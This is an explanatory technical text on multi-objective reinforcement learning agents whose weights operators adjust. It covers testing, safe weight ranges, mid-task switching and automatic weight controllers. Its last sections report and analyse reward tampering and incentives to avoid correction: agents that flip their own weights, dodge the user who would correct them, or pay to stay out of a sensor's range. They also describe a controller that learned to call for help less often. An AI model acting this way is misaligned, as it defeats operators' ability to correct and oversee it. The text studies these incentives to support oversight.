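Testers can tell a correct dead zone from a broken control by measuring regret, which is the best possible score at the current weights minus the agent's actual score. A cart that is right to keep the same policy has no regret, but one that ignores its weights has regret as soon as they cross a boundary. Abels and colleagues changed the weights every 50,000 steps and measured regret over the last 250,000. Their full method averaged 0.07, compared with 0.28 for a standard network that did not take the weights as input. Both agents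 were still learning, so the experiment did not test frozen policies. Measuring regret also requires knowing the best possible score. In larger tasks, testers can substitute the score of a specialist trained at the same weights.

Trained networks often handle sudden jumps in reward badly. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, an objective earned nothing until the city had produced more than five units. The best policies either produced more than five or spent nothing on that objective, but the agent often produced a few units and stopped, which used resources without earning the reward. A halfway setting can therefore be worse than either extreme, and testing only the two ends of the range will not reveal this.

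### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose an agent has three policies. The first scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, the second scores 0 on speed and 10 on safety, and the third scores 4 on each. The operator has a slider that gives weight w to speed and 1 − w to safety. The last column of the table replaces the third policy with a better compromise that scores 6 on each.

| Weight on speed | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | (6, 6) |
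|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The compromise worth (4, 4) always scores 4, and one of the extremes always scores at least 5. The agent therefore never chooses the compromise, and it switches from all safety to all speed as w passes 0.5. The compromise worth (6, 6) always scores 6, while the fast policy scores 10w and the safe policy scores 10(1 − w), so the agent chooses the compromise for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

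Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found the first case in a game where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. They trained agents at 11 weightings, but the agents found only two of the game's ten optimal solutions, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. The hypervolume was still 97% of the maximum (777.66 out of 801.84).

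Tossing a coin between the two extremes would give (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4). Similarly, a delivery robot that alternated between the short and long routes would average a reward of 9 and a hazard cost of 2.5. The middle route, which no weight selects, has the same hazard cost but a reward of only 8.7. But alternating would send the robot through the loading bay every second trip, at a hazard cost of 4. If the operator wants no single trip to be that dangerous, the middle route is better, which the averages don't show.

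Chebyshev scoring, a different formula, can reach such compromises. It measures how far each option falls short of the best possible value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, it selects (4, 4) for speed weights between 0.375 and 0.625. Shah and Jeewa found three of the submarine's ten solutions with it instead of two, but in a second game it found fewer solutions than the weighted sum. When Ambadkar and colleagues tried another non-linear formula, one version made the training signal too noisy to control.

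### Strict priority orders

An operator may want a strict priority order instead of a trade-off. The agent then compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that under this rule, the tiniest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second. If the delivery robot followed the rule literally, it would drive for an extra hour to reduce its collision risk by a millionth.

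Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, made a workable version for a simulated delivery robot that could not climb steps of 10 cm or more. Its operator also wanted it to keep off lawns, but not if this meant attempting a step. The frozen policy proposed 16 paths at a time. Jia and How adjusted each path to reduce its lawn cost f without raising its step risk g. They moved it against the direction

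$$\nabla f + \lambda\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2},\; 0\right)$$

∇f and ∇g are the directions in which f and g rise fastest, and φ is the rate at which the step risk has to fall. If leaving the lawn already lowers the risk fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ adds the smallest correction needed. The robot then kept the paths with nearly the lowest step risk, narrowed these to those with nearly the least lawn, and chose among those by progress towards the door. "Nearly" means within a small tolerance, which keeps the robot from giving up a good path over a trivial difference in risk.

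They ran 60 deliveries three times with each method:

| Method | Completed deliveries | Lawn per delivery | Deliveries with no lawn | Failures at a high step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| Three tuned weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 |
| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 2.0 |

The robot drove about 9 metres further per delivery with the priority order. The weighted sums did worse because the amount of lawn varied from route to route. If the weights make one high step as bad as 20 metres of lawn, a robot facing 10 metres of lawn will rightly cross it, but one facing 30 metres will try the step and get stuck.

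Where the costs stayed on a similar scale, a well-tuned weighted sum did as well as the priority method, but it needed more tuning. In a test where a robot arm moved a rod between obstacles, the priority method succeeded every time as its main parameter varied from 0.1 to 1,000. Among the weights that Jia and How tried over the same range, only a weight of 1 gave the weighted sum full success. A priority order is therefore attractive to an operator who has no time to retune.

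The method plans only a short way ahead, and in three runs the robot moved onto ground that carried a low penalty at first but led to a dead end, where it could not climb back onto the pavement. Chance outcomes cause another difficulty. In many priority methods, the agent must reach a threshold on the first objective and then do its best on the second. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent of this kind that would settle on a policy even though another was better on average. With a threshold in the formula, values no longer add up from one step to the next as the learning method assumes.

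### Constraints and minimum weights

A constraint sets a limit that the agent must stay within while it maximises reward. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a safety weight is different, because whether the agent meets the safety requirement then depends on the weights chosen. Their method has a high probability of staying within its limits throughout learning, but its basic form must start from a policy already known to be safe. Their proof that the method can reach every safe trade-off depends on allowing random choices.

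That matters when the limit applies to an average. If the delivery robot may incur an average hazard cost of 2, it earns the most reward, 8.67 on average, by taking the short route on a third of its trips. The robot meets the limit, but each of those trips has a hazard cost of 4. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit should be zero for outcomes such as serious accidents, because any higher limit builds in an arbitrary level of acceptable risk.

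A cost limit can also be a setting. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a single trained policy that accepts different cost limits during deployment. These limits need testing as much as weights do. *GAS* (2026) reports a comparison in which an earlier method exceeded tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. The obvious test is to plot the actual cost against the limit at several values.

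A simpler safeguard is to forbid low safety weights. The delivery robot stops using the loading bay when its cost weight is more than two thirds of its reward weight, so a minimum cost weight of 1 works if the reward weight is fixed at 1. If the operator raises the reward weight to 3, the robot will use the bay again, so the minimum has to apply to the ratio of cost weight to reward weight. Even then, a minimum prevents careless settings but does not forbid any action.

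### A test procedure

Fumarola and Ruan recommend treating the settings as safe only where someone has measured their effects. Combining their method with the rank correlations gives a practical sequence of steps.

1. **Freeze the copy that will go into service.** Results from another copy are not a substitute.

2. **Sweep the settings.** Move each weight through its whole range in small steps, then vary several together. If the weights have to sum to 1, keep the others in a constant ratio. Add extra points wherever behaviour changes suddenly.

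3. **Include combinations that training did not use.** Fumarola and Ruan chose their 96 by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal slices and draws once from each. Report the worst region as well as the average. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that training for average performance can favour a policy that neglects a difficult region if fewer than half the draws come from it. Fumarola and Ruan drew cost weights on a logarithmic scale, so only about a tenth of their random draws were above 2, the part of the range an operator would need in an emergency.

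4. **Measure outcomes on every objective.** Correlate each weight with each outcome, including outcomes it should not affect. In Snake, this could show whether eating remains really depends on the collision weight. Use layouts that the agent has not seen, as Fumarola and Ruan did.

5. **Compare action probabilities on the same observations.** Different settings lead an agent to different places, so outcomes alone mix up how it decides with what it happens to meet. Fumarola and Ruan recorded one set of observations and fed it to the policy at every setting. They counted a copy as collapsed if its action probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average. They also measured how sharply the policy π responds to a small change ε in the settings m:

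$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o, m)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid o, m+\varepsilon)\big)}{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2}\right]$$

   D_KL measures how far the action probabilities for observation o differ before and after the change.

6. **Record where behaviour freezes or turns reckless.** Fumarola and Ruan's agent sometimes froze at very high cost weights because it expected danger almost everywhere, and its unsafe shortcuts came from a high reward weight with a low cost weight. At high temperatures it dithered in narrow lava corridors, where it needed to move precisely. A frozen agent has an excellent collision rate, so testers should also record how long it stands still.

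7. **Fix the admissible range and the largest step.** Exclude the regions found in step 6, with a margin. Then limit how far the operator can move a setting at once, and make the limit smaller where S is large. Suppose the delivery robot uses the loading bay below a cost weight of 0.67 and starts to wait endlessly at doorways above 2.5. The operator might be allowed values from 0.8 to 2, in steps of 0.2.

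The software that accepts the operator's commands should enforce these limits, because an operator responding to an alarm may not remember them.

### What the tests cannot show

Even a large test can miss rare accidents. Fumarola and Ruan ran 512 episodes for each trained copy at each setting. A copy that had no collisions in 512 episodes could still have a true collision rate as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would have about six collisions daily.

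The larger problem is how the agent behaves in situations outside the test set. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested leading methods in environments with different starting conditions and dynamics. It compared the agent's hypervolume in each environment with the best available one and found that the methods generalised poorly. The hypervolume results show that the agents' outcomes got worse, but not whether the weights still pushed them in the right direction. A tester would have to repeat the rank correlations in every new environment to find out.

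Constraints have the same weakness. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites diabetes-control agents that learned under safety constraints and then violated them on simulated patients not seen in training. A delivery robot tested in dry corridors may likewise respond well to its cost weight there but badly on a wet floor, where its usual way of avoiding people no longer works. The admissible range is therefore valid only for the conditions in which it was measured, and the operator should record those conditions with it.

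A sweep also holds each setting constant for a whole episode. A robot can pass at cost weights of 0.8 and 2, yet behave badly if the operator switches between them while the robot is halfway through the loading bay.

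## Changing a setting in the middle of a task

If a network has no memory, its next action depends only on the current observation and settings. An agent switched to a cautious setting halfway through a task therefore acts as it would have in the same place had it been cautious from the start. But a cautious agent would seldom have been in that place. During training at a cost weight of 2, for example, the delivery robot hardly ever enters the loading bay. If the operator raises the weight from 0.5 to 2 while the robot is halfway through the bay, the policy has to act in a place where it has had almost no training at that weight.

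### Three tests

The most thorough test so far is the hazard alarm in Fumarola and Ruan's maze. The controller scaled the agent's estimate of future cost by how much that estimate had recently varied. During the ten-step move to the cautious weights, it also raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.4. Collisions fell from 6.1% to 1.7%, and the typical distance to the nearest dangerous ghost grew from 2.4 to 5.8 cells. In the dungeon game, deaths after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, and the agent gave up 9.6% of the reward it would otherwise have collected from that point on.

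The 6.1% collision figure may describe a different network rather than the same one left in its reward-seeking setting, in which case part of the improvement could come from differences in training. Fumarola and Ruan also compared agents by their cost over the 100 steps after an alarm. The full design scored 0.017 and an agent whose network never reads the settings scored 0.061, the same digits as in the collision result. The scores are still useful for comparing designs. The library of 64 specialists scored 0.030, and the agent with settings appended to its observation scored 0.036, hardly better than the 0.039 of an agent trained to a fixed cost limit, which has no settings to change.

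The Tetris test by de las Heras Molins and colleagues was much smaller. They ran one game of 1,000 steps, about a minute of play, moved all the weight to rotating pieces at step 500, and judged the result by eye. They attributed the short lag in the agent's response to a layer of the network that carries information from one step to the next. With such a layer, the agent's input after the change still includes information about what happened under the old settings. The effect of that information faded quickly in Tetris, but it might last longer in another network.

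A walking robot is a harder case, because a badly timed change can make it fall over. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid with one weight on obeying speed commands and another on giving way when someone pushes or pulls it. They changed the weights every 4 seconds during simulated 12-second walks, under either a steady command or a steady pull of 20 newtons, and the robot moved smoothly from one behaviour to the other. In separate trials with sudden shoves of 50 newtons, the robot stayed upright in 35% of runs with all the adjustable weight on commands and in 50% with all of it on giving way. Those trials kept the weights constant, so they did not test changing the weights during a shove, when an operator might well do so.

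### When switching itself causes the trouble

Control engineers have long known that switching between two controllers can be unstable even if each works well alone. In an invented example, a robot following a line on the floor can have errors in its sideways position and its heading. Under controller A, the next sideways error is twice the current heading error, and the heading error drops to zero. Under controller B, the next heading error is twice the current sideways error, and the sideways error drops to zero.

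Suppose the robot starts with a heading error of 1. Under A alone, it has a sideways error of 2 after one step and no error after two. Under B alone, the error is gone after one step. But if the operator alternates between them, starting with A, the error grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each controller removes one kind of error by briefly creating another, and the operator switches controllers before the new error is gone.

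The cure in this example is to keep each controller for at least two steps. Engineers call such a minimum the dwell time. Suppose that under every controller an error can at first grow to at most C times its size, while this upper limit shrinks at a rate λ. Any dwell time T that satisfies

$$T > \frac{\ln C}{\lambda}$$

is long enough for the error to be smaller at each switch than at the one before. If C is 3 and λ is 0.5 per second, 2.2 seconds will do.

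Gain scheduling relies on slow change. An autopilot needs to move the control surfaces by different amounts at different airspeeds. Engineers therefore tune its gains, which set how strongly it responds, at several airspeeds, and the autopilot adjusts them as the measured airspeed changes. This normally works because airspeed changes slowly compared with the time the aircraft needs to settle.

Neither method gives a guarantee for a learned policy. The formula needs values for C and λ, which nobody can read off a neural network. It also assumes that all the controllers steer towards the same target, whereas a new cost weight may send the robot to a different corridor. Stability also doesn't prevent the robot from hitting someone. Developers can still measure how long the agent takes to settle after a change, and then test it with changes at the shortest interval the operator will be allowed.

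Changing the weights slowly can also change behaviour abruptly. If the controller in the maze had interpolated linearly, the cost weight would have been 0.59 times the reward weight after four steps and 0.75 times after five. The delivery robot changes routes at a ratio of 2/3, so with the same schedule it would behave the same for four steps and then turn round on the fifth.

Choices between routes can be unstable in a different way. Suppose a crowd sensor sets the cost weight, and it reads "busy" near the bay and "quiet" at the fork where the routes divide. The robot sets off for the bay, turns back when the weight rises, and sets off again when it falls. It never delivers the parcel, even though either route would have been fine.

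### Changing the discount factor

A new discount factor can also make an agent drop a plan that it has already begun. Economists call a person time-inconsistent who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but who takes the $100 when the day arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which ways of discounting avoid this. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. The agent keeps to its plan in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

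$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

An agent will keep to its plan in every task only if the weights it gives to different time steps stay in the same proportions, though they may all grow or shrink together as time passes. A constant discount factor of 0.95 meets this condition because each step's weight is always 0.95 times the one before. If the operator changes the factor to 0.90, the proportions change, and the agent will abandon its plan in some tasks.

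In the earlier choice between a reward of 10 in ten steps and a reward of 5 in two, suppose the smaller reward stays two steps away wherever the agent is. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent heads for the 10. If the operator lowers the factor to 0.90 after one step, the larger reward is nine steps away and worth 3.87, while the smaller one is worth 4.05, so the agent takes the 5. If the operator lowers it after two steps instead, the larger reward is worth 4.30 and the agent continues toward the 10.

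The agent that gives up on the far reward receives its 5 at step three instead of step two. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is worth 4.29 at the start, compared with 4.51 for going straight to the near reward and 5.99 for going straight to the far one. With a factor of 0.90, it is worth 3.65, compared with 4.05 for going straight to the near reward. The early change therefore leads to a worse result than going straight to the near reward under either factor.

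Lattimore and Hutter also describe an agent that postpones its reward forever. At each step it can collect a reward or move on, and the available reward rises slowly from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and ignores later ones. It always moves on, planning to take the slightly better reward at the next step, but then sees a better one after that, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts rewards by a constant factor of 0.9 per step stops at 3/4, because 4/5 one step later is worth only 0.72.

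The problem in that example arises without any change by an operator, because the horizon moves along with the agent. But an operator could cause the same behaviour by hand. Raising the factor above 0.9375 just before the agent takes the 3/4 would make it wait for the 4/5. Raising it above 0.96 would then make the agent wait again, and the operator could keep raising the factor without ever reaching 1. A fixed deadline is safer. An agent that counts only results before Friday is time-consistent as long as nobody moves the deadline, while an agent that always counts only the next two days is not.

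How much damage can a change do? Lattimore and Hutter measure regret, the value the agent loses by its original discounting because it keeps replanning. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \epsilon + D_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D_{k,k+1}, \qquad D_{j,k} = \sum_{i \ge \max(j,k)} \big|d^j_i - d^k_i\big|$$

D is the total difference between two sets of discount weights, and t is the step by which the original plan has at most ε of value left to collect. In a long enough run the first two terms become negligible, leaving only the total size of all the changes. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, but large changes may not be, since Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the regret comes close to the bound.

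For a change one step into a long run, the bound works out as follows:

| Change in discount factor | Bound on regret | Most the agent could collect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.949 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 to 0.98 | 49.5 | 100 |

Cutting the discount factor by 0.01 near the top of the scale puts as large a share of the total at risk as cutting it by 0.05 lower down, because both cuts halve the agent's horizon. An operator should therefore measure a change by its effect on the horizon, not on the factor. The sum also includes every change separately, so lowering the factor and restoring it an hour later counts twice against the allowance.

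An operator who lowers the discount factor because the old one was wrong will not mind some regret measured by the old factor. But they will mind the wasted step in the corridor, because it is a loss under the new factor too. This all assumes that the agent acts as though its current discounting will last. An agent that expects the change may behave quite differently.

### People and automatic controllers

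People react slowly compared with most agents. In the two seconds someone might need to notice an alarm and move a slider, the Tetris agent takes about 33 steps, and Leng and colleagues' humanoid, which chooses an action 50 times a second, takes 100. For hazards that develop this fast, only another program can change the weights in time.

Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that changes the weights while a four-legged robot carries loose boxes on its back. They trained a policy with one weight on walking and one on keeping the boxes steady, froze it, and then trained a second network to set the weights from the robot's sense of its own movement. On one real slope, the weight on the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 as it set off on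 the flat, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

Two safeguards limit how fast the weights can change. The second network holds each choice for 0.08 seconds (the dwell time), and its training penalised large changes between consecutive choices. The penalty was weaker when the robot's posture or orders were changing quickly, so that it could still react. Namura and colleagues do not report what happens without either safeguard. The dwell time is fifty times shorter than the interval in the humanoid test. It may be safe here because the second network, unlike an operator changing the weights by hand, trained with the frozen policy in the loop, and any pattern of switching that shook the boxes off would have reduced its reward.

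The robot succeeded in 85% of its real trials, compared with 67.5% for one trained with a single fixed set of weights. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from changing the weights during the walk. In simulation, the robot with changing weights succeeded in 69.9% of runs, but the best constant weights for each terrain and load, chosen in hindsight, reached 73.8%. The automatic controller is useful because it saves someone the work of finding those weights, but this is tuning rather than oversight.

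*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant to oversight. The agent operates on a nine-square grid with one fruit tree and one box of batteries. Every action uses energy, and the game ends when the energy runs out or the agent asks for help. A frozen policy takes two weights as input, one on gathering fruit and one on energy. An outer network sets these weights at every step and receives reward only for survival. Liu and colleagues call the network's output an emotional preference, meaning only that it shifts priorities with the situation.

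| How the weights are set | Steps survived | Games that end in a call for help |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant weights | 12.88 | 100% |
| Rule: energy while batteries remain, then fruit | 14.53 | 100% |
| Outer network | 14.97 | 64% |
| No weights; agent trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 3% |

The handwritten rule comes within half a step of the outer network, and anyone can read it. For an operator who has to answer for the agent, that seems worth the small difference. The last column also shows a risk. Asking for help ends the game, so a controller rewarded for survival learned to ask less often. In a real robot, the same incentive could reduce contact with people, even though nobody told the controller to avoid them.

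The weights' labels can also be misleading. In a larger version of the game, with a third weight on safety, the outer network sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy when there were no batteries left to collect. At that setting, the frozen policy had usually asked for help early in training, so it had little practice in some low-energy situations. Its untrained behaviour there happened to prolong the game, and the outer network had learned to exploit this. Someone who saw the high energy weight in a log would draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent was doing. An automatic controller searches the whole range of settings for whatever raises its own reward, including settings where the labels no longer describe the agent's behaviour.

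Liu and colleagues propose several safeguards, none of which they tested. The main one is a safety floor, a minimum for the safety weight that rises with the danger:

$$w_{\text{safe}} \ge \eta(s)$$

where η(s) depends on the situation s. On a scale where the two weights sum to 1, the delivery robot leaves the loading bay alone once its cost weight passes 0.4, so a floor of 0.5 whenever people are about would keep it out, whatever the outer network preferred. They also suggest logging the weights, switching to a tested fallback policy when the weights jump or the situation is unfamiliar, and letting a person override the controller. The override should replace the controller's output. If the operator only nudges the weights while the controller keeps running, the controller may move them back at the next step.

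This suggests letting the program make the fast changes while a person sets the floor, the allowed range and the goal that the program pursues. The person's settings change rarely enough that someone can think about each change first.

### Rules for making the change

The switch to a cautious setting should be fast, but the return can be slow. Ghosts in the maze were typically 2.4 cells away before the switch and moved one cell per step, so a ghost could reach the agent before a ten-step ramp finished. If tests show that the agent tolerates an immediate jump to its cautious setting, the operator should use the jump. On any ramp, the intermediate settings must also be in the admissible range, because a setting halfway between two safe ones may be bad.

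To find the total delay, the operator should add up the time it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do, complete the ramp, clear the network's memory and physically slow the robot. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second with a 3-second delay travels up to 3 metres in that time. If people step out 2 metres ahead, changing a weight cannot protect them, and the robot needs an emergency stop. Delay can also lead to overcorrection. An operator who sees no response within a second and raises the weight again may end up with a robot that will not move. The operator should wait out the measured lag before making a second change.

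The effect of a new weight depends on how far the robot has got with its task. Suppose the loading bay's hazard cost of 4 builds up evenly along the way, and turning back incurs the cost so far a second time but loses no reward. At the entrance, a cost weight above 2/3 sends the robot to the long route. A quarter of the way in, turning back is better only if the weight is above 2. Beyond three eighths of the way, going on is better at any weight. A robot that drives on after the operator has raised the weight to 2 may therefore be responding correctly, and an operator who still wants it out has to instruct it to leave.

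Some tasks should not stop in the middle. If a software agent has deleted the old copy of a customer database but not yet written the new one, increasing the weight it gives to caution could make it stop and leave the firm with neither copy. Designers should mark the points at which a change can safely take effect. A routine change can wait for the next such point, but an emergency change needs a tested way to finish or undo the current step.

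**Return to normal.** Fumarola and Ruan's kind of alarm may clear while the danger remains, so restoring the old settings as soon as it clears can be premature. Their estimate of future cost takes the settings as an input. Once the agent is cautious, the estimate falls because the agent will be careful, even if the ghost has not moved. Going back to reward-seeking would then set off the alarm again. Fumarola and Ruan list hysteresis among the possible safeguards, which here means a lower threshold for switching back than for switching to caution. The designers could also compute the alarm at the normal settings throughout, since the agent would return to those. A minimum time in the cautious setting guards against any remaining rapid switching.

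After ten minutes on the long route, the delivery robot has a different queue of parcels and less charge, and restoring its old reward-seeking weights may now make it hurry through the bay to catch up. The program can switch the robot to more cautious weights by itself, but a person should check the robot's situation before approving the switch back.

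## How an agent that expects a change behaves

Most of the experiments described so far gave the agent no way to foresee a change to its settings. A delivery robot in daily service could learn to expect one if it passes the same crowd sensor every morning and sees its cost weight rise each time. Whether it starts to avoid the sensor depends on how it scores the trips that would follow the change.

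### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. They separated three kinds:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future reward by the weights that will be in force when the reward arrives.
- A realistic agent scores the whole future by its present weights, but correctly predicts that it will act on the new weights after a change.
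- An ignorant agent also scores the whole future by its present weights, and plans as though it will go on acting on them.

The hedonistic and realistic agents are anticipating agents because they take the change into account when planning. The ignorant agent may have the same information, but it does not use it to plan. Once the weights change, the ignorant agent acts on the new ones as readily as the other two do.

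Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that fits the hedonistic pattern. It sends its moves through a text interface, and a bug lets it send a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every position. Once it sends the command, it has no reason to play well, but it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

Everitt and colleagues concluded that the power to rewrite goals is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic, because a realistic agent will not change its goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly found that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will not choose to alter that function or its discount factor. Both papers treat a stable goal as the safe outcome, which is reasonable if the designers chose the right goal, but this stability is an obstacle for an operator who has to correct a wrong weight.

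### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three kinds of agent in a small grid world. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

$$R_t = w_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + w_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

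Each weight is either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with the weights the wrong way round, so it earns reward for rocks. If it walks over the user's square, the user sets both weights correctly. Two other squares on the grid each flip one of the weights when the agent stands on them.

The hedonistic agent flips the diamond weight, so that both weights are 1, and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The realistic agent avoids the user and the two squares, and gathers rocks. Visiting the user would be a loss by its current weights, because it would then gather diamonds. The ignorant agent does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. It may have to push out rocks that it delivered earlier.

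On this map, the ignorant agent gets the correction only because the user stands on its direct route to the rocks. It has no reason to seek the user out, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have kept gathering rocks.

These results rest on three assumptions:

1. The weights are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. A robot with a lamp that displays its cost weight would break this assumption if people made way for it when the lamp signalled caution. The robot could then gain from a change in the weight because of how people react to the lamp.
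2. The weights carry no information about how the world works. If the user's reaction to a changed weight revealed something useful, a realistic agent would have a reason to provoke that reaction.
3. The reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the weights later become. A designer who adds a penalty for every change of weight breaks this assumption, and gives the agent a reason to prevent changes.

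Under these assumptions, a realistic agent's only possible reason to influence its weights is to preserve them. An ignorant agent has no reason to influence its weights, even if they carry information, because it plans as though it will never see the later values. A hedonistic agent may have a reason to tamper with its weights unless they already give every state the maximum reward.

The ignorant agent's indifference is also a danger. It has no reason to break or protect the channel through which new weights arrive. It would have walked over a weight-flipping square if one had been on its shortest route. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this a self-modification risk that arises from indifference. A delivery robot of this kind might tear off the antenna that receives the operator's commands while squeezing past a shelf to save a second. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between a realistic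 and an ignorant agent depends on whether it is more important to protect the weights from accidents or to let the user change them. An operator who wants oversight needs to be able to change them.

### One hundred deliveries

Suppose the delivery robot has 100 trips left at a cost weight of 0.5, and the operator is about to raise the weight to 1, which will move it from the short route to the long one. Let $V_w(\pi_{w'})$ be the score per trip, at cost weight w, of the policy that the robot follows at cost weight w′. Each kind of agent uses a different one of these values for the trips after the change:

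$$\underbrace{V_{1}(\pi_{1}) = 7}_{\text{hedonistic}} \qquad \underbrace{V_{0.5}(\pi_{1}) = 7.5}_{\text{realistic}} \qquad \underbrace{V_{0.5}(\pi_{0.5}) = 8}_{\text{ignorant}}$$

Over 100 trips, the hedonistic agent expects 700 points, the realistic agent 750 and the ignorant agent 800. All three would expect 800 without the change, so the hedonistic agent expects to lose 100 points from it, the realistic agent 50 and the ignorant agent none.

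These losses are also the most that each agent would give up to prevent the change. If the robot could stay out of the crowd sensor's range by taking a detour that lowered its score by 0.3 points a trip, or 30 in total, both the hedonistic and the realistic agent would take it. If the detour lowered the score by 0.7 points a trip, only the hedonistic agent would. The ignorant agent would not give up any points for a detour.

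Other changes to the cost weight separate the agents more clearly:

| New cost weight | Route after the change | Hedonistic | Realistic | Ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | +200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Short | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Long | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | Long | −200 | −50 | 0 |

The realistic agent loses only when a change alters its behaviour. It can never gain from a change, because its present policy is the best one for its present weights. The hedonistic agent gains or loses whenever its score changes, even if it keeps to the same route. It would therefore favour cutting the cost weight to zero. Doubling both the reward weight and the cost weight would raise its total to 1,600 without changing the route of any trip.

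The realistic agent would give up 50 points only if that were certain to prevent the change. A detour that lowered the chance of the change from 90% to 40% would be worth 25 points. With 10 trips left, preventing the change would be worth no more than 5 points. With a discount factor of 0.95 per trip, preventing it would be worth only about 10 points even with all 100 trips left. Short runs and short horizons weaken the incentive to interfere, but to remove it, designers have to change what the agent maximises. For example, they could add a reward that makes the agent indifferent to the change or, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes, reward the agent as though it had rejected the change.

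Foresight also matters when the agent cannot prevent the change. In the earlier example, an ignorant agent headed for the far reward of 10, turned back when the operator lowered its discount factor, and so collected the 5 a step late. A realistic agent would foresee that it would turn back, and would go straight to the 5. Foresight also gives the agent a reason to resist. If it could block the change, it would carry on to the 10, because its discounting is time-consistent until the operator intervenes. At the start, it values the 10 at 5.99 and the 5 at 4.51, so it would give up as much as 1.48 to block the change.

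### Why a setting is another fact about the world

Designers can build a hedonistic agent without meaning to. In the discussion of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a commenter argued that a number can equally well be called a parameter of the reward function or a fact about the environment that is relevant to reward. He imagined three slot machines whose odds sometimes change without notice. After each change, he would choose badly until he learned the new odds. In his second case, the odds stay the same, but the machines pay out food, friendship and rest, and his needs change without his being able to sense them. He would again choose badly for a while. An indicator light showing the odds would help in the first case in the same way that a feeling of hunger would help in the second.

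A conditioned policy is in the same position, because its reward is one fixed function of the situation s, the weights w and the action a:

$$R(s, w, a) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

This formula doesn't restrict changes in w to those made by the operator. If the robot's actions can affect the next value of w, a robot that maximises total reward will manage w much as it manages its battery charge. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, using diagrams of which quantities affect which. They show that once the reward function can change, the agent has an incentive to gain reward by influencing that function instead of the rest of the world.

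An ordinary reward maximiser may try to influence its weights w, but not every agent that reads w will. Designers can give the policy w as an input and still score the agent's future by the w in force when it makes each decision, as in the realistic and ignorant agents. The incentive to influence w also has no effect if the agent cannot do so, although this is hard to guarantee when an operator sets w after watching what the agent does.

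### When training produces anticipation

Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that a frozen policy still acts as if it were maximising the reward it was trained on, so knowing that reward can help predict its behaviour. Whether a deployed agent anticipates changes to its objective therefore depends largely on how its learning program handled such changes.

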